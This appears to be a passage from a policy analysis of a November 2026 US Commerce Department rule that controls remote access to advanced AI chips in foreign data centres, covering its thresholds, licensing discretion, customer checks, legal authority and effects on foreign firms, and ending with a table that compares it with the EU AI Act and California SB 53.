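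Lawyers also differ on how many countries are under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22, while Katten names 24. The State Department identifies these countries to control weapons sales. If it added one more, every company from that country could come under a compute rule without anyone considering how those companies use compute.

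The word "for" is even vaguer. Suppose a French company rents 1,000 H100s and sells a language model to a bank in Lebanon, a country on Katten's list. Under the wording that Holland & Knight quotes, the French company is providing a model to a covered company, so the supplier of the data centre's chips may need a licence even though the bank never uses them. BIS could have limited this part of the rule to models that a covered company commissions.

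An older control seems to have no minimum size. Since November 2023, section 744.23 of the export regulations has required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country. BIS has now reinterpreted this to cover chips in a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half of the compute. A site with 100 H100s that rents 60 of them to a Chinese company could therefore fall under the older control, although 60 H100s are less than a tenth of the new threshold.

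The rule's text does not apply to chips in American data centres because, as National Law Review points out, nobody has exported them. A Chinese company could apparently rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the rule. American officials may find it easier to monitor a site at home, but leaving those chips out makes it harder to argue that requiring a licence for 1,000 H100s in Poland is strictly necessary.

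### What officials can decide and demand

BIS reviews data-centre applications case by case, and according to Legal 500, the rule leaves open which factors it will consider. An official could therefore refuse one operator and approve a similar one without departing from any published standard. For the five countries with a higher diversion risk, BIS has named some factors, including the effect on US security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's export controls and how well its government works with BIS. The last two depend on the applicant's government, so a careful operator in Malaysia could be unable to get chips because of officials it does not control.

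The United Arab Emirates has better terms. BIS presumes that it will approve most applications for chips going there, and transactions involving only companies on an approved list need no licence. There may be sound security reasons for this. But the licences have reportedly come with promises to invest in American AI infrastructure, and without published criteria outsiders cannot tell whether a country earned its terms through good controls or through investment. If BIS published criteria, Malaysia or Brazil could also see how to qualify for the same treatment.

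BIS can also impose the new licence requirement on individual companies through "is informed" letters, which appear to have no expiry date.

The demands for information are more mixed. The monthly reports are reasonable because they describe shipments and leave out code, data and what the customer does with the chips. The customer checks are more intrusive, and the results go first to a private company. A server maker could learn who rents from each data centre it supplies and who owns those customers. If the server maker also sells cloud services, it would get a competitor's client list. ECRA's secrecy clause restricts what BIS may publish, but the rule appears to set no limit on how long a supplier may keep this information or how else it may use it.

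BIS also expects suppliers to ask for more information than they need to determine whether a licence is required. The licence requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the checks must cover any direct or indirect ownership or control from a listed country. They would pick up a German software company with one small investor in Shanghai, even though that investor would not trigger the licence requirement. BIS wants the broader checks so that companies cannot escape the requirement "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Asking only about stakes of at least 25%, the threshold Egan and Heim use in their KYC scheme, would probably reveal most such restructurings and spinoffs while leaving out small investors.

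The presumption against silent data centres makes practical sense because the data centre knows its customers and the supplier does not. But the data centre may be silent because its contracts or local privacy law forbid it to name them. A supplier will often find it easier to drop such a buyer than to investigate, and the buyer then loses its chips without an official decision it could appeal. BIS could accept an independent auditor's signed statement that covered companies have access to less than 12,000,000 TPP. The supplier could then resolve the doubt without seeing the customer list.

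### In force before the comments

BIS announced the rule on 15 November and put it into force four days later. It is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Existing operators need their licences 29 days after that, which leaves BIS little time to read the comments, correct the rule and tell the operators what has changed.

The risk of stockpiling could justify not publishing a draft first for shipments to the five countries, but it is a much weaker reason for rented compute. BIS gave existing operators 90 days anyway, and its intentions were already largely known. It had supported a bill on the subject, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported before the release that officials were finishing the text.

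Even so, Morrison Foerster writes that the industry had not expected some of the changes. One may be the new requirement that chip factories get a licence to ship certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". According to Holland & Knight, designers based in Israel cannot qualify, so those without approval faced immediate disruption. If BIS had published a draft, they could have explained the problem before it disrupted their production.

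The timing suggests political pressure. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned days earlier amid a scandal involving one of the company's customers, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response. The scandal may help to explain why officials released a text that contradicts itself about recommender systems, but it does not explain the policy itself, because they had been discussing the problem for much longer.

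BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. This direction from outside BIS also makes the rule harder to scrutinise. Companies must send their comments to BIS, which did not write the text and may not be free to change it. The reasons for choosing 12,000,000 TPP may be in files outside the Commerce Department, where the department's inspector general cannot see them. BIS could publish the calculation behind the threshold and a list of the outside meetings that all three bodies held about the draft.

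The public will also learn little about how BIS uses the rule. The monthly reports go to BIS, and nothing appears to require it to publish how many licences it grants and refuses, how long it takes to decide, or how many "is informed" letters it sends.

### Whether BIS had the power

ECRA gives the government control over exports of goods, software and technology. A customer who rents computing power from a data centre abroad receives none of these, and BIS used to accept that this put the service outside its rules. WilmerHale quotes BIS's earlier advice that "providing computational capacity would not be subject to" the export regulations. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access through the cloud, so it probably doubted that it already had this power. Congress has not passed the bill.

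The government replies that the rule is "a logical extension of existing controls", which already deny the chips to companies from the listed countries. There is a good case for this, since BIS can plainly control chips and export licences have long depended on what the buyer intends to do with the goods. Congress's failure to pass a bill proves little, because some members may have thought the bill unnecessary.

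The government's case is strongest for new shipments, where BIS restricts a chip's export because of its intended use. It is weaker when an operator changes the use of chips already abroad. BIS's regulations count a change of end use as a transfer within a country, but no hardware changes hands.

The hardest case for BIS is a data centre that imported its chips lawfully and has served the same Chinese customer since 2024. This case involves no new export and no change of use. WilmerHale observes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition such an operator would violate by continuing without a licence.

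BIS may never have to answer that question. It has threatened to restrict future exports to operators that do not comply, and its powers to refuse them new chips are much harder to dispute. A data centre that cannot replace its chips will soon lose customers, so most operators will probably apply for a licence whether or not the law requires one.

A court is unlikely to settle the matter soon. Under the APA, BIS's earlier advice would count against the agency, but under ECRA a challenger would face the same narrow test and catch-all clause on which Changji Esquel lost. No lawsuit against the rule was publicly known by early December.

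A company could get a fuller hearing if BIS penalised it, and BIS's account of the past could lead to such a case. The preamble asserts that the 2023 control "has never been limited" to companies that receive the chips themselves. On that reading, some rentals have been illegal for three years. BIS wants companies that violated the control to report themselves. National Law Review criticises this as a retroactive ban, and companies did have reasons to think that rentals were lawful:

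- In May 2025, BIS treated supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies as a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A red flag calls for further checks and is not a ban in itself.
- A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explained the 2023 control as a limit on exports to companies with headquarters or parents in the listed countries, wherever those companies were located.
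- The same guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators whose activities complied with the export regulations to stop using chips they already had, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside sanctions against two American broadcasters because the regulator had not given them fair notice of what its rules prohibited. If BIS fined an American supplier for a 2024 sale, the supplier could make a similar argument. Until a court rules on that argument, a company has to decide whether to confess to a sale that BIS calls a violation but that may have been legal.

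### Foreign firms and their governments

A data centre company in Malaysia has less protection than its American supplier. Its owners and staff did not elect the Congress that passed ECRA or the president whose officials wrote the rule. It also cannot bring most of the constitutional claims still available to American companies, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. It can comment on the rule, ask its own government to complain, or try to manage without American chips.

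A Malaysian cloud firm also competes with American companies that face fewer restrictions. If it and an American cloud firm order the same chips for neighbouring sites in Johor, only the Malaysian firm's supplier needs a licence under the five-country control. There is a legitimate reason to treat the two differently, because BIS can punish an American parent more easily if something goes wrong. Both firms also remain subject to the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. Still, the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage, so they have no reason to question it.

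The rule also puts pressure on foreign governments. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or by blacklisting companies, according to The Vanguard USA. The week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. BIS could agree to rely on such checks when a foreign government carries them out well. Operators would then answer to officials accountable to their own courts and voters, and BIS would need less information about the operators' customers.

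European and Californian laws also bind outsiders. An American developer that offers a model in the EU must follow the AI Act even though it has no vote there. But the developer can leave the European market and keep its customers elsewhere. A data centre can avoid BIS's rule only by finding another source of advanced chips, and there are very few such sources.

The table compares the three regimes against the ten safeguards listed by Sastry and colleagues, and adds two rows on thresholds. It includes general laws and institutions that apply alongside each regime.

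| Safeguard | BIS rule of November 2026 | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 12,000,000 TPP of access | 10^25 FLOP of training | 10^26 operations of training |
| Who can change the threshold | BIS, by another rule | The Commission, subject to a veto | The legislature |
| Limit on the types of control | Weak, because of the catch-all clause | A list of powers in the Act | Publication and reporting duties |
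| Limit on information | Weak on customers' owners | A test of necessity | Items listed in the Act |
| Limit on the entities covered | By nationality and amount of compute | By type of model | By compute and revenue |
| Notice and comment | Only after the rule took effect | Usually, on draft changes | Public hearings on the bill |
| Whistleblower protections | Most federal staff | Company and national-authority staff | Some safety staff at developers |
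| Independent inspector | Commerce's inspector general | European Ombudsman | State Auditor |
| Advocate inside the regulator | None | None | None |
| Judicial review | Very narrow, except for penalties | Broad | A court decides each penalty |
| Advisory board | Technical advisory committees | Scientific panel | None required |
| Public reports | None required on licences | List of models with systemic risk | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |
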